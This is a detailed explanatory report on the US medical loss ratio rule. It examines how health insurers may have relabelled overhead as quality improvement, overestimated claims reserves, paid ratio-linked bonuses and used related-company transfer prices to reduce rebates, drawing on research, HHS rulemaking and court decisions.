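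The size of the increase suggests that the rule was not its main cause. Cicala and colleagues estimated that claims had risen by about 11 percent by 2013 at insurers covering 40 percent of the individual customers in their sample, with a much smaller and uncertain effect on employer coverage. Health spending across all three markets rose by 84 percent. The study left out self-insured employers, but the researchers said that their costs tend to follow those of large-group plans, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Increases in healthcare spending the largest driver behind premium growth*. The MLR rule doesn't apply to self-insured plans, so a similar rise in their costs would point to broader causes in American health care.

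## Did insurers relabel overhead as quality improvement?

Some insurers did, but the amounts were small. Federal examiners have caught insurers reporting overhead as quality improvement activities (QIA), which count towards the minimum ratio. Spending on QIA is only about 1 percent of premiums, and the regulation excludes most kinds of overhead by name, so relabelling accounts for little of the rise in insurers' ratios after 2011.

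### What counts as quality improvement

The current definition, in eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality*, starts with four general requirements. The insurer must design the activity to improve health and to make good outcomes more likely in objectively measurable ways. The activity must serve particular customers or groups of customers, although it can also benefit other people if that adds no cost. It must also be based on medical evidence, accepted clinical practice or the criteria of a recognised body, such as a medical association or government agency.

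An activity counts as quality improvement only if its main purpose is one of five: to improve health outcomes (for example, by coordinating care for people with chronic diseases), keep patients from returning to hospital after they go home, make treatment safer, encourage healthy living or make better use of health data.

These requirements concern the design of an activity more than its results. A diabetes programme that follows medical guidelines and tracks its patients can count as quality improvement even if the patients end up no healthier.

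The regulation then lists 14 exclusions. The broadest covers activities designed primarily to control costs. Others cover marketing, fraud prevention, checking doctors' credentials, negotiating contracts with doctors and hospitals, and running a system to process claims. The last excludes anything the regulation does not expressly allow, unless the insurer persuades HHS to approve it.

Most utilisation review, in which an insurer checks whether treatment is necessary, does not count as quality improvement. Reviews during or after treatment never count, and reviews beforehand count only to the extent that they improve quality. For example, an insurer can count the cost of checking a new prescription for dangerous interactions with a patient's other drugs, but not the cost of checking whether a cheaper drug would work.

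Many activities both improve health and save money, such as programmes that keep people with heart failure out of hospital. These programmes can count as quality improvement as long as saving money is not their primary purpose, so an insurer near the minimum ratio has a reason to describe them in medical terms.

### Three hard cases

A nurse hotline usually serves several purposes. Suppose the nurses cost $1 million a year in pay and benefits, and spend 60 percent of their time helping patients manage illnesses and the rest explaining which doctors the plan covers. The insurer can count $600,000 as quality improvement, because the regulation excludes hotline work that does not meet that definition.

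The insurer can't count a share of its rent or phone bill, or the cost of advertising the hotline to employers, as quality improvement. If it hires another company to run the hotline, it has to leave out that company's overhead and profit too. HHS describes these limits in its explanation of the 2022 amendment (Federal Register, 2022).

The cost of a shared computer system is harder to divide than an employee's pay. eCFR's *Expenditures related to Health Information Technology and meaningful use requirements* lets insurers count technology that a quality improvement activity needs, such as patient portals, electronic health records and software that tracks whether a treatment works. But if a system mainly handles billing and claims, the insurer can't count any of its cost, even if the quality improvement staff also use it. The same applies to an ordinary software licence, so if an employee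 spends half the week on quality improvement, the insurer can count half of that person's pay but none of the cost of the software.

Several commenters asked HHS to let insurers count a proportional share of overhead, such as offices and general computer systems, as quality improvement. HHS refused because an insurer would need these even if it did no quality improvement. It had also found that many insurers had no accurate way to calculate that share and often chose one arbitrarily.

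The third case is a wellness reward. If an insurer pays $50 to each customer who finishes a stop-smoking course, it can count the $50 as quality improvement, but not the cost of working out who earned it. It also can't count a reward that its premiums or claims already reflect, since the same money would count twice. Before 2021, only insurers in the group markets could count these rewards, but a 2020 HHS amendment extended the credit to the individual market. Of the three cases, the reward is the easiest to verify, because the examiner can check whether customers received the money.

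### The 2010 negotiations

The ACA did not specify which activities improve quality, and the NAIC had only a few months to decide. It adopted a reporting form and instructions in August 2010 and a model regulation in October, which it sent to HHS on October 27, according to a presentation from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2010). HHS released its own rule less than four weeks later, according to the law firm Proskauer's *HHS Releases Guidance on Medical Loss Ratio Requirement Under PPACA*.

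Doctors were among those who wanted a narrow definition of quality improvement. The American Medical Association (AMA) said that early drafts would have let insurers count a wider range of spending on health information technology, according to American Medical News (2010). The AMA also worked with the NAIC on standards to stop insurers from counting the same expense in several categories. It welcomed HHS's decision not to treat administrative expenses as care. The final definition left out agents' commissions, the cost of building doctor networks and some anti-fraud spending.

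The AMA had a financial interest in this outcome, because an insurer that can't reach the minimum through quality improvement activities may have to spend more on claims, which include doctors' fees.

From 2012, HHS let insurers count the cost of switching to ICD-10, a new set of codes for recording diagnoses, as quality improvement, up to 0.3 percent of premiums. This expense was close to ordinary administration. The allowance ended after the first reporting year in which HHS required the codes, and the cost of maintaining them does not count. Quality improvement spending averaged about 0.8 percent of premiums, so an insurer with average spending could have used the full allowance to raise its reported total by more than a third.

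### The flat 0.8 percent option

In 2018 HHS let insurers add a flat 0.8 percent of premiums to the numerator for quality improvement activities (QIA) instead of itemising their spending. The option was available starting with their reports for 2017, and it did not require them to show that they had spent anything.

HHS argued that itemising took a lot of work and produced much the same figure every year. Insurers that reported QIA had spent an average of 0.7 percent of premiums on it in 2011 and 0.8 percent in each year from 2012 to 2015. HHS also thought that many insurers were doing this work but not reporting it, because the credit was too small to justify the paperwork. A flat amount would let them claim the credit.

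However, the average covered only insurers that had reported some QIA. HHS offered the same 0.8 percent of premiums to insurers that had reported none, while those that spent more could keep itemising. An insurer that spent nothing on quality improvement could therefore meet the 80 percent minimum by spending 79.2 percent of premiums on claims. If it had $100 million in premiums, it could save up to $800,000 in rebates. HHS expected the option to reduce rebates by about $23 million.

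The City of Columbus and other plaintiffs sued in August 2018 over this and other changes to the ACA's rules, and Philadelphia joined them in January 2019. In *City of Columbus v. Cochran*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2021) ruled that the option was illegal. Democracy Forward's *Federal Court Rules Trump Admin Undermined ACA, Strikes Down Four Trump-Era Policies* gives the plaintiffs' side.

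The court based its decision mainly on the ACA's requirement that insurers report the share of premiums their coverage "expends" on improving quality. HHS argued that a fixed percentage satisfied this requirement, but the court held that "expends" refers to money an insurer has actually paid out, not an average of what other insurers spent in earlier years. The court also noted that Congress had let HHS adjust the minimum ratio when the individual market was unstable, but not to save insurers paperwork.

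The court found HHS's reasoning inadequate as well. The American Academy of Actuaries had suggested that insurers stop dividing QIA into five categories but still report the actual total. This would have reduced paperwork without giving credit for money that insurers had not spent. HHS never responded to the suggestion when it made the rule, and it told the court that the suggestion was too insignificant to need a response. The court disagreed, partly because of the $23 million that customers stood to lose.

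HHS had also argued that insurers would keep investing in quality because healthier customers cost less to cover. The court replied that Congress would not have created the rule if it had thought that incentive was enough. The court accepted that HHS had good evidence of low and steady reported spending on quality, but found that this did not justify crediting every insurer with the average.

HHS deleted the option, and insurers had to itemise again in their reports for 2020. When HHS revised the rules in 2022, a commenter asked it to bring the flat amount back. HHS declined, citing the judgment.

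### What examiners found

The 2022 amendment limited quality improvement activity (QIA) expenses to those "directly related" to improving quality. HHS proposed it after examining insurers' records and finding that they used the category very differently. Some counted only direct costs, such as the pay of staff who worked on quality improvement. Others included marketing, lobbying and their parent companies' overhead.

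Examiners also found that some insurers reported more than a service had cost them or counted the expense of promoting their quality programmes to employers. Some included the cost of calculating how much quality improvement spending to report. The earlier regulation described which activities qualified but not which of their costs an insurer could include, so some of these insurers may have believed they were complying.

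HHS responded with a long list of costs that insurers must leave out, including rent, utilities, executives' salaries, travel, company parties and wall art. Most commenters supported the change. HHS agreed with commenters who said that benefits such as health coverage and pension contributions were part of the cost of employing quality improvement staff. Insurers can therefore count those benefits in proportion to the time the staff spend on quality improvement.

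The treatment of outside companies was more controversial. Some commenters said that excluding these companies' overhead and profit would discourage insurers from hiring experts. They pointed out that insurers can count a doctor's whole fee, including the part that covers rent and profit. HHS answered that quality improvement is the insurer's own job, whereas treating patients is the doctor's. An insurer that runs a programme itself can't count its overhead or profit, so it shouldn't be able to count another company's when it hires one to do the work.

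This prevents an insurer from counting overhead as quality improvement by outsourcing it. But it also gives insurers more to gain from classifying a service as medical care rather than quality improvement, because a service that a clinic can bill as care counts in full.

The amendment applied to reports for 2021, which were due in July 2022. HHS said it would not penalise insurers for honest mistakes in that first year, since some needed time to change their contracts. It had already been rejecting the most blatantly ineligible expenses during examinations.

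### Bonuses that depended on the insurer's ratio

Examiners found that some insurers avoided rebates more directly, by paying bonuses to doctors and hospitals. Insurers can count these bonuses as claims. Some had agreed to pay them whenever the insurer's medical loss ratio fell below a set level, such as the federal minimum, and others paid them when their profits exceeded a certain amount.

The insurer in the earlier example spends $77 million of its $100 million in premiums after taxes and owes a $3 million rebate. If its contract promises a group of doctors a bonus equal to any shortfall below 80 percent, it pays them the $3 million, reports the money as claims and reaches exactly 80 percent. Its customers get no rebate, and the doctors earn the bonus regardless of the quality of their care.

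The insurer still loses the $3 million unless it is connected to the recipient. HHS noted that the incentive was especially strong when one company owned both the insurer and the doctors or hospital. In some cases the bonus went to the parent company, which did not treat patients.

In April 2022, Bloomberg Law's *Insurers’ ‘Gaming’ of Obamacare Provision Seen Boosting Premiums* reported that federal agencies, academics and employer groups agreed that insurers were using unwarranted bonuses to avoid refunds. HHS changed the regulation the following month. Insurers can now count a bonus only if it depends on clearly defined, measurable and well-documented clinical or quality standards that apply to the doctor or hospital.

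A bonus can still reward doctors for saving money if it also meets this quality test. Some commenters wanted HHS to accept savings alone because many newer payment schemes reward doctors for lowering the total cost of care. HHS replied that good schemes already measure quality, and that bonuses without quality standards could encourage doctors to withhold care. Insurers can still pay bonuses that lack these standards, but they can't count them toward the medical loss ratio.

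One commenter asked for an exception for payments that had kept doctors and hospitals solvent during the COVID-19 pandemic. HHS praised the insurers that made the payments and said it might revisit the question, but it did not grant the exception. The payments may have helped patients more than many bonuses that qualify, but they had no quality standard attached.

The new test makes the worst contracts easier to reject once an examiner has read them, but they are still hard to find. Insurers report only their total bonuses for each state and market and do not have to describe the terms. An insurer could also choose a standard that its doctors already meet, because HHS requires the standard to be clear and measurable but does not require it to be demanding.

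### How much money was involved

HHS estimated that limiting QIA to direct costs would give customers $49.8 million a year in higher rebates or lower premiums. It did not know how many insurers had included overhead, so it assumed that half of those reporting QIA had, based on how often examiners found problems. Examiners had seen overhead inflate QIA by 33 to 50 percent, and HHS used the midpoint, 41.5 percent.

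HHS's estimate for bonuses, $12 million a year, had a weaker basis. HHS assumed that the largest 5 percent of bonuses, those worth at least 1.06 percent of claims, might depend on the insurer's own medical loss ratio. Some of these could have rewarded good care, and some smaller bonuses could have been improper.

The two estimates, both based on 2019 data, total $61.8 million, or about 2.5 percent of the $2.46 billion in rebates for that year. Unless HHS was wrong by a very large factor, neither practice can have raised premiums much nationally.

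The effect on a typical insurer's ratio was also small. If an insurer spends 0.6 percent of premiums on quality improvement but reports 41.5 percent more than that, its ratio rises by a quarter of a percentage point. That would reduce the rebate by about $250,000 for an insurer below the minimum with $100 million in premiums, and would make no difference to an insurer comfortably above the minimum, which owes no rebate.

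HHS examines some insurers because it suspects a problem, so it may have overestimated how common the practice was. But examiners miss any overhead they can't identify from an insurer's records.

An examination of a Medicaid plan, which comes under a separate rule, found inflation on a smaller scale. The accounting firm Myers and Stauffer (2023) cut Amerigroup Iowa's reported quality improvement spending for the year ending in June 2021 from $55.4 million to $47.8 million. The plan had overstated this spending by 16 percent, but the error was only about 0.3 percent of its total spending on claims and quality improvement. The plan had also understated its claims by $63.6 million, and it passed Iowa's 89 percent minimum after the corrections.

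Cicala and colleagues looked for relabelling in the individual market by comparing QIA spending in 2010 with that in the three years after the rule began. This spending per customer rose by about 12 percent more at insurers that had been below the minimum than at the others. The result is not statistically significant, and the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 12 percent to a rise of about 44 percent.

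Even a 44 percent rise in spending on quality improvement activities would have added less than half a percentage point to these insurers' medical loss ratios, which went up by 7.3 points, because that spending was only about 1 percent of premiums. The estimate for 2013 alone is higher, at about 45 percent, which might mean that insurers took time to learn how to use the category, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change.

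Cicala and colleagues also compared insurers' claims before and after all the adjustments the formula allows. The adjustments raised the ratio by only 2 percentage points more for insurers that would owe a rebate than for others. That difference could still save an insurer with $100 million in premiums as much as $2 million in rebates. But it is twice average QIA spending, so relabelled overhead is unlikely to account for most of it.

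### Why there was little room for relabelling

An insurer's overhead is many times larger than its QIA spending, so a looser definition could have weakened the rule much more. An insurer that relabelled $10 of overhead to avoid a $10 rebate on a $100 premium would report QIA of at least 10 percent of premiums, about ten times the average. Cicala and colleagues point out that an increase large enough to matter could attract attention.

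The exclusions help because they cover many of an insurer's biggest administrative expenses. An insurer can argue that its nurses spend their time on quality improvement, but it is much harder to argue that an advertising campaign or a claims-processing system is quality improvement. The ban on proportional shares also removes a calculation that an insurer could easily manipulate. But insurers get no credit for some useful work, such as preventing fraud.

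A cap limits how much an insurer can gain by relabelling overhead, even if nobody detects it. However much an insurer exaggerated its ICD-10 costs, it could count no more than 0.3 percent of premiums as quality improvement. The flat 0.8 percent option didn't limit claims in this way, because insurers could still itemise to claim more.

Itemising gives examiners something to check, though it does not prevent false entries. Insurers must keep records that support the amounts they report, including the share of employees' time they count as QIA. Examiners were able to find lobbying costs in one insurer's QIA because the insurer had itemised its expenses. If it had claimed the flat amount instead, they would have had no list of expenses to examine.

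### What the data cannot detect

Cicala and colleagues' 2010 baseline for QIA may already include relabelled overhead. Insurers first reported QIA spending for 2010, when they already knew it would soon affect their rebates. If they relabelled overhead from the start, comparing later years with 2010 would not reveal it. The steady average of 0.8 percent from 2012 to 2015 doesn't rule out relabelling either, since overhead could have made up a constant share of it.

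Reported QIA is also an unreliable guide to how much quality improvement insurers do. An insurer whose ratio is well above the minimum gains nothing by reporting QIA and may not bother. If its ratio later falls and it starts to report the same work, its QIA will rise even though it has not relabelled any overhead. Activities also qualify based on their design, so the totals include programmes that meet every requirement but do not help patients.

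Most importantly, these figures cannot show overhead or profit that an insurer reports as claims. The improper bonuses were reported this way, so they would not have appeared as a rise in QIA. Claims are also far larger than QIA. An insurer with $80 million in claims and $1 million in QIA would gain as much by overstating its claims by 1.25 percent as by doubling its reported QIA.

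## Did insurers overestimate claims to avoid rebates?

Some insurers probably overestimated claims to avoid rebates. *Accounting-Based Regulation* (Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk, 2018) and *Do Health Insurers Manage Their Medical Loss Ratios?* (Plummer and Wempe, 2021) both found that insurers at risk of owing rebates tended to overestimate their claims. The overestimates reduced rebates by roughly 10 to 17 percent in the rule's early years. Most insurers with a reason to overestimate do not seem to have done it deliberately.

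### Why the ratio contains an estimate

Because some bills arrive late, an insurer's claims figure includes a reserve, its estimate of what it still owed on March 31 for the previous year's care. Health insurers usually base the reserve on how quickly bills arrived in the past, according to a presentation on health reserves from the Casualty Actuarial Society. Suppose an insurer has paid $73 million in claims by March 31, and in earlier years it had paid 94.8 percent of the final total by then. It would expect total claims of $77 million and report a reserve of $4 million. If it assumed 92.4 percent instead, its reserve would be $6 million.

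That choice can decide whether customers get a rebate. If the insurer sells individual policies, collects $100 million in premiums after taxes and fees, and spends $1 million on quality improvement, its ratio is 78 percent with the lower reserve. With the higher reserve, its ratio is 80 percent, the minimum needed to avoid rebates, although it has not paid for any more care.

The extra $2 million in the reserve reduces the insurer's reported profit that year, but when the remaining bills come to $4 million, the insurer adds the unused $2 million back to its profit.

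CMS requires insurers' top executives to sign a statement attesting to each report.

### Why a correction recovers only part of the rebate

Insurers update each year's claims in their next two reports, as CMS's *Filing Instructions for the 2025 MLR Reporting Year* explain. The 2025 report, for example, includes 2023 claims as they stood at the end of March 2026. By then the insurer has had more than two years to receive and pay late bills, so it has to estimate much less.

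The updated claims go into the three-year average. Suppose the insurer's premiums stay constant and its ratio is exactly 80 percent in the two years before and the two years after the 78 percent year. If it reports an accurate reserve, the 78 percent year lowers three successive averages to 79.3 percent. The insurer owes about $700,000 each time, or roughly $2 million in total.

If the insurer sets its reserve $2 million too high, its first average is 80 percent and it owes no rebate. The next two reports use the corrected ratio of 78 percent, so it pays $700,000 for each. Customers never receive the $700,000 they would have been owed for the first report, because correcting the claims later does not change that report's rebate.

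Customers can lose the whole rebate if the insurer's ratio improves. If the ratio rises to 82 percent after the weak year, neither of the later averages falls below 80 percent. An accurate reserve would have produced one $700,000 rebate, which the overestimate eliminates.

An insurer can also repeat the overestimate every year. If its true ratio is always 78 percent, it should pay $2 million a year in rebates. If it adds $2 million to each new reserve, its average stays at 78.7 percent, because the average always includes one inflated year and two corrected ones, and its yearly rebate falls to $1.3 million.

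### What the later figures revealed

Eastman and colleagues (*The Accounting Review*, 2021) used these updates to check insurers' original estimates. If an insurer later revised its claims down, its first estimate had been too high. They had data on several hundred insurers from 2003 to 2014, according to *Health insurers are over-reporting the cost of benefits*, an article from Ohio State University's Fisher College of Business, where Van Buskirk works.

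One overestimate of claims is not evidence of manipulation. The Casualty Actuarial Society presentation notes that any single estimate will probably be wrong, though an actuary's best estimates should be right on average. Honest insurers should therefore overestimate about half the time.

Of all insurers in the study, 49 percent overestimated their claims, compared with 63 percent of those with an incentive to do so, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Some Health Insurers Fudged Medical Spending Numbers* (2021). Eastman and colleagues inferred from this difference that about 14 percent of insurers with the incentive had deliberately overestimated. Accounts of the study describe that group differently. ThinkAdvisor refers to publicly traded, for-profit insurers, while Fisher College of Business gives avoiding a rebate as an example of the incentive.

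Subtracting 49 percent from 63 percent gives an estimate of 14 percent, which probably understates how many insurers inflated their reserves, because some of them would have overestimated by chance anyway. Suppose 49 percent of honest insurers overestimate and every insurer that inflates its reserve does too. About 27 percent of insurers would then have to inflate their reserves to bring the total to 63 percent, which still leaves nearly three quarters reporting honestly. Van Buskirk stressed that manipulation was not universal and expected many people to be surprised that the estimate was as low as 14 percent.

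Chance could also produce some of the link between overestimates and avoided rebates. If an insurer's customers turn out healthier than expected, its final ratio will be low and its original reserve too high, even if it estimated honestly.

The evidence was strongest among publicly traded insurers, particularly those that had often had to correct their published accounts. That pattern is harder to explain by chance. Careless accounting alone should have made their estimates too low about as often as too high.

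Researchers had already found insurers adjusting their reserves in response to regulation. *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors* (Eastman 2017) reviews this work on property and liability insurers, such as car insurers. Managers at these companies generally choose a reserve from a range that actuaries recommend. Petroni (1992) found that companies close to failing a regulator's test of financial strength set their reserves too low, which made the companies look healthier.

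The evidence on price regulation is mixed. Grace and Leverty (2010) found that insurers under strict price controls set their reserves too high, which could help them argue for higher prices. Nelson (2000) found the opposite, but Grace and Leverty considered that analysis incomplete because it left out other influences on reserves.

### How much customers lost

Eastman and colleagues estimated that insurers in their sample underpaid rebates by $219 million over five years, or about 10 percent. The problem was more common in the individual market.

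Fisher College of Business puts the shortfall at roughly $400 million, including insurers outside the sample. That seems high for five years, since rebates for 2011 to 2015 totalled about $2.8 billion and a 10 percent underpayment would be closer to $300 million. The $400 million would be about 10 percent of the roughly $4 billion that insurers refunded from 2011 to 2017, a total that Managed Healthcare Executive's *Insurers Are Overestimating Costs, Lowering Rebates Owed to Policyholders* (2021) takes from the study.

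Plummer and Wempe's estimate is somewhat higher. They calculated that overstated claims reduced rebates by $190 million to $325 million for 2011 to 2013 alone, or 10 to 17 percent of the rebates insurers paid.

They also found that insurers well above the minimum understated their claims. These insurers had no rebate to avoid, so a lower reserve increased their reported profit. The understatements averaged between 14 and 34 percent of pre-tax earnings. The earlier study by Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe found that high ratios moved down towards the minimum, and understated claims may account for some of that movement.

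A shortfall of $300 million over five years is $60 million a year, or about 0.02 percent of premiums in the three regulated markets. That is close to HHS's later estimate of $61.8 million a year for relabelled overhead and improper bonuses combined. Customers who were due a rebate lost a noticeable part of it, but the shortfall barely affected what people paid for insurance overall.

Overestimated reserves also can't explain much of the lasting rise in claims that Cicala and colleagues found. Insurers' ordinary annual accounts add the year-end reserve to claims and subtract the previous year's reserve, so a reserve that is $2 million too high every year raises reported claims only in the first year.

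### Honest caution

An insurer can have good reasons to set a high reserve. If bills exceed its estimate, it still has to pay them, so state regulators want it to hold enough money for a bad outcome. *Claims Reserve Margin in the Health Annual Statement* (Lang and McLeRoy, 2023) explains that actuaries generally add a safety margin to satisfy the NAIC's instructions and their own professional standards.

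Under CMS's instructions, insurers may use cautious estimates of unpaid bills in their state accounts but must use "the most accurate estimate of actual payments" in the medical loss ratio (MLR) report. Insurers may therefore need two figures for the same bills. An insurer that copied the cautious figure into its MLR report would overstate its ratio, even if it did not intend to avoid a rebate.

Caution alone would not explain the difference between 49 and 63 percent, unless the insurers with an incentive to overestimate were also more cautious for some other reason. But caution does make individual cases hard to judge. Van Buskirk said it was impossible to tell from the data whether a particular insurer had biased its estimate or made an honest one that turned out too high.

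Under CMS's instructions, reserves should not be "consistently overestimated" and should, on average, match how bills actually arrived after the three previous reporting years. An insurer whose reserves were too high every year would fail that standard even if it had only been cautious, so CMS can object without proving that the insurer meant to avoid rebates.

CMS's *Filing Instructions for the 2016 MLR Reporting Year* contain the same warning and list claims liabilities among the subjects CMS clarified that year. Both studies use earlier data, so they cannot show whether the clarification helped.

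### Proposed remedies

Eckles suggested that regulators could reduce the incentive to overestimate by counting only claims that insurers had already paid, or by introducing a clawback that would make insurers repay what they had saved through earlier overestimates.

Counting only paid claims would remove the need for an estimate, but it would leave out claims the insurer still owed. The insurer in the example had paid $73 million by the end of March and spent $1 million on quality improvement. Its ratio would be 74 percent instead of the true 78 percent, so on a single year's figures it would owe $6 million instead of $2 million. CMS could wait another year for the remaining bills, but that would delay customers' rebates by a year.

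Regulators could instead count every bill in the year the insurer pays it. This would work fairly well for an insurer of constant size, because late bills from the previous year would replace those missing from the current one. But a growing insurer would appear to spend too little, because its late bills would come from a year when it had fewer customers. Insurers could also raise their ratios by paying some bills early.

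A clawback would keep the estimate but remove most of the reward for inflating it. In the first example, once CMS knew the true claims, it would recalculate the original average as 79.3 percent and collect the unpaid $700,000. An insurer that had made an honest mistake would pay the same amount, which it would have owed if its estimate had been accurate. Unless CMS charged interest, insurers would still benefit from having the money in the meantime.

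A fair clawback would also have to correct estimates that were too low. An insurer that underestimates its claims may pay too large a rebate, and it can't easily recover the money from former customers. CMS could let the insurer deduct the excess from later rebates. If corrections could only increase what insurers owed, even those that estimated honestly would pay too much on average.

CMS already collects most of the information it would need to correct for overestimated claims. Insurers report both their original and updated claims figures, but the rebate formula uses only the updated one. The optional limit on rebates already compares what an insurer owed for each of the three years with what it has paid, but the limit can only reduce the rebate.

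CMS made this kind of correction in risk corridors, a temporary ACA programme that shared some of insurers' gains and losses with the government. It adjusted the programme's payments for errors in the previous year's claims reserves. Insurers reported the adjustment on the same form as their medical loss ratios.

CMS has not adopted either remedy for rebates. When the rule began, it required insurers to count claims reserves (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), and reserves still counted in the reports insurers filed in 2026. The rebate formula in those reports adds no charge for rebates that an insurer avoided earlier. Unpaid claims also count under the separate rules for Medicare Advantage (eCFR) and private Medicaid plans (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016).

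Eastman and colleagues blame lax oversight as well as the design of the rule. CMS usually examines an insurer's reserves after the actual bills are known, but its findings can come very late. CMS completed its examination of Network Health Plan's report for 2017 in December 2025, more than seven years after the report was due.

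## Can an insurer meet the ratio by paying companies it owns?

An insurer can meet the ratio by paying companies that share its corporate owner, such as clinics and pharmacies, if they treat patients or supply drugs. These payments count as claims, but the owner keeps any profit they contain. Researchers have found that UnitedHealthcare pays its sister company's doctors more than other doctors, although it pays less than rival insurers do at its own surgery centres. They have not shown that insurers set these prices to avoid rebates.

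### How the profit moves

Suppose an insurer selling to individuals collects $100 million in premiums after taxes and fees and reports no spending on quality improvement. Its customers' care costs $74 million at market prices, so it owes a $6 million rebate. Clinics with the same owner provide $40 million of that care. If the clinics raise their prices by 15 percent, they charge $46 million for the same care, the insurer's claims rise to $80 million, and it owes no rebate.

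| $ million | Clinics charge market prices | Clinics charge 15 percent more |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | 100 | 100 |
| Paid to outside doctors and hospitals | 34 | 34 |
| Paid to the group's own clinics | 40 | 46 |
| Rebate to customers | 6 | 0 |
| Left for the insurer's overhead and profit | 20 | 20 |
| Extra income for the clinics | 0 | 6 |

The insurer has $20 million left in both cases, but its owner gains $6 million through the clinics, which have no minimum ratio to meet. Patients get the same care as before, although those who owe a share of each bill pay more for it.

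Economists call the price that one part of a corporate group charges another a transfer price. Raising it is more profitable for the group than padding costs at an independent hospital, because the group keeps the whole increase without changing the premium. An independent hospital would keep the extra money itself, and the insurer would gain only if it could then charge a higher premium. Later figures partly undo the effect of an inflated claims reserve, but not that of a raised transfer price, because the insurer actually paid the clinics the $46 million.

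If customers will accept a higher premium, the group can keep more money. With $110 million in premiums, the insurer needs $88 million in claims. Its clinics could charge $54 million for the same care, which costs them $40 million to provide, and the group would have $36 million for overhead and profit. An insurer without its own clinics could keep only $22 million.

The method works best for a group that supplies much of its customers' care. If the clinics provided only a tenth of the $74 million in care, they would have to charge 81 percent above market prices to eliminate the same rebate. An insurer with a ratio of 88 percent has no rebate to avoid, so a higher transfer price would only move profit from one subsidiary to another.

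Owning clinics can also be profitable when the insurer pays them market prices. If the clinics normally make a 10 percent profit on the $40 million they receive, then $4 million of what the insurer reports as claims is profit for its owner. Independent clinics would have earned the same amount, so customers lose nothing, but the group gains a source of profit that the ratio does not limit.

### What the regulation counts as a claim

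Whether a payment counts toward the ratio depends on what it buys and who provides the service. Section 158.140 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires insurers to count what they pay doctors, hospitals and other suppliers for the care their policies cover. The section has no separate rule for payments to related companies and doesn't test whether prices match the market.

The rule is stricter about vendors, the companies that insurers hire to run part of their coverage. A pharmacy benefit manager (PBM), for example, manages an insurer's drug coverage by negotiating with drug makers and paying pharmacies. If a PBM pays an independent pharmacy $80 for a prescription and bills the insurer $90, the insurer can count only the $80, because the other $10 covers the PBM's administration and profit.

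But if the PBM fills the prescription itself, the insurer can count the whole payment. *CCIIO Technical Guidance (CCIIO 2011—002)* (Cohen 2011) allows this for services that a vendor provides through its own employees, including related administrative costs, and gives a PBM's mail-order pharmacy as an example. If that pharmacy charges $90, the insurer can count all $90, even if an independent pharmacy would have charged $80.

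HHS has closed one gap in how the rule counts drug refunds. Manufacturers often refund part of a drug's price to the PBM. Since 2022, insurers have had to deduct these refunds from claims even if the PBM keeps them. Before then, insurers deducted only the refunds they received themselves, so a group that owned both an insurer and a PBM could keep the refunds in the PBM without lowering the insurer's ratio.

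Insurers can also pay doctors a fixed amount per patient (capitation) instead of a fee for each service. The whole amount generally counts as claims, including the part that covers the doctors' administrative costs. According to Cohen, doctors and hospitals that charge for each service don't have to separate their overhead from their medical fees either.

Some medical groups accept a fixed payment and then arrange for other doctors to provide the care. Federal guidance from 2012 lets insurers count these payments toward the ratio if the group meets four conditions. *Alternative Provider Reimbursement Models*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, lists them. The group must have a contract to provide or arrange care, and it must bear the cost if patients need more care than expected. It must coordinate that care, for example by tracking results and sharing clinical information. Any administrative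 work the payment covers must relate to the care and be done for the group or its doctors.

The same task can therefore count as care or as overhead. If a medical group processes claims to pay its own doctors, the cost can be part of the insurer's claims. If the group handles customers' appeals for the insurer, the insurer has to leave that cost out of its claims. A company that owns both the insurer and the medical group has some freedom to choose which one does the work.

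An outsider would struggle to see any of this in an insurer's report. Cohen confirmed that insurers don't have to report prices claim by claim or list the administrative fees they pay to each vendor. The vendor only has to tell the insurer how much of its total fee paid for care. CMS examiners can ask for contracts with related companies, but the regulation sets no benchmark for judging the contract price. The 2022 ban on counting bonuses that aren't tied to quality standards doesn't help, since a group can raise its clinics' ordinary fees instead.

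Still, not every payment inside a group helps the ratio, because an insurer has to treat a fee for computer systems or claims processing as overhead whoever receives it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Reports show health insurers skirt medical loss ratio rules* (2025) cites an overly broad claim by the health news site STAT that all the payments UnitedHealth makes to its own businesses count as expenses under the MLR rules.

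### How much insurers pay their own companies

When the rule began, the largest insurers owned fewer medical businesses than they do now. CVS, which owns pharmacies and a PBM, merged with the insurer Aetna in 2018, and Cigna bought the PBM Express Scripts the same year. UnitedHealth Group, which owns UnitedHealthcare, runs its medical, drug and technology businesses under the name Optum. More than 90,000 doctors work for Optum or are affiliated with it.

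*Mapping vertical integration in US health insurance*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses company accounts to show how much of these businesses' 2025 revenue came from related companies. Vertical integration means that one company owns several stages of supply, here insurance and medical care.

| Owner | Business | Revenue ($ billion) | From related companies ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
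| UnitedHealth | Optum Health (medical care) | 100.5 | 63.6 | 63% |
| UnitedHealth | Optum Rx (drug benefits) | 154.6 | 96.9 | 63% |
| CVS | Pharmacies and shops | 139.4 | 45.6 | 33% |
| Elevance | CarelonRx (drug benefits) | 43.4 | 18.9 | 44% |
| Elevance | Health services | 28.3 | 21.2 | 75% |
| Humana | Pharmacies | 13.0 | 11.7 | 90% |
| Humana | Primary care | 6.0 | 3.8 | 63% |

These totals show how much money could include a markup, but not how large the markup is. A drug business spends much of its revenue on the drugs themselves. The totals also include money from self-insured employers and public programmes, so they are much larger than the payments that affect rebates under the 80/20 rule.

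An insurer can also pay related companies a lot for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule. Kaiser Permanente, for example, has long combined non-profit health plans and hospitals with partnerships of doctors. In 2024, its health plans collected about $105 billion from outside the group and paid at least $67.5 billion to its hospitals and doctors.

Transactions between UnitedHealth's subsidiaries were also well established before Congress passed the ACA. *Medical Loss Ratio Reform Can Help Curb Corporate Power*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calculates that they made up 15 percent of the company's business in 2008. UnitedHealth expected the share to reach 27 percent in 2025. The rule may have encouraged the increase.

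### Medicare Advantage plans with related companies

Companies rarely publish their transfer prices, so researchers have looked for indirect signs that these prices are high. Brookings' *Medicare Advantage spending, medical loss ratios, and related businesses* examined insurers' filings with state regulators for 2016 to 2019. In 2019 UnitedHealthcare sent 17 percent of its medical spending to related companies, more than double its 2016 share. CVS and Aetna sent 13 percent, about five times as much as in 2016, mainly because of their merger.

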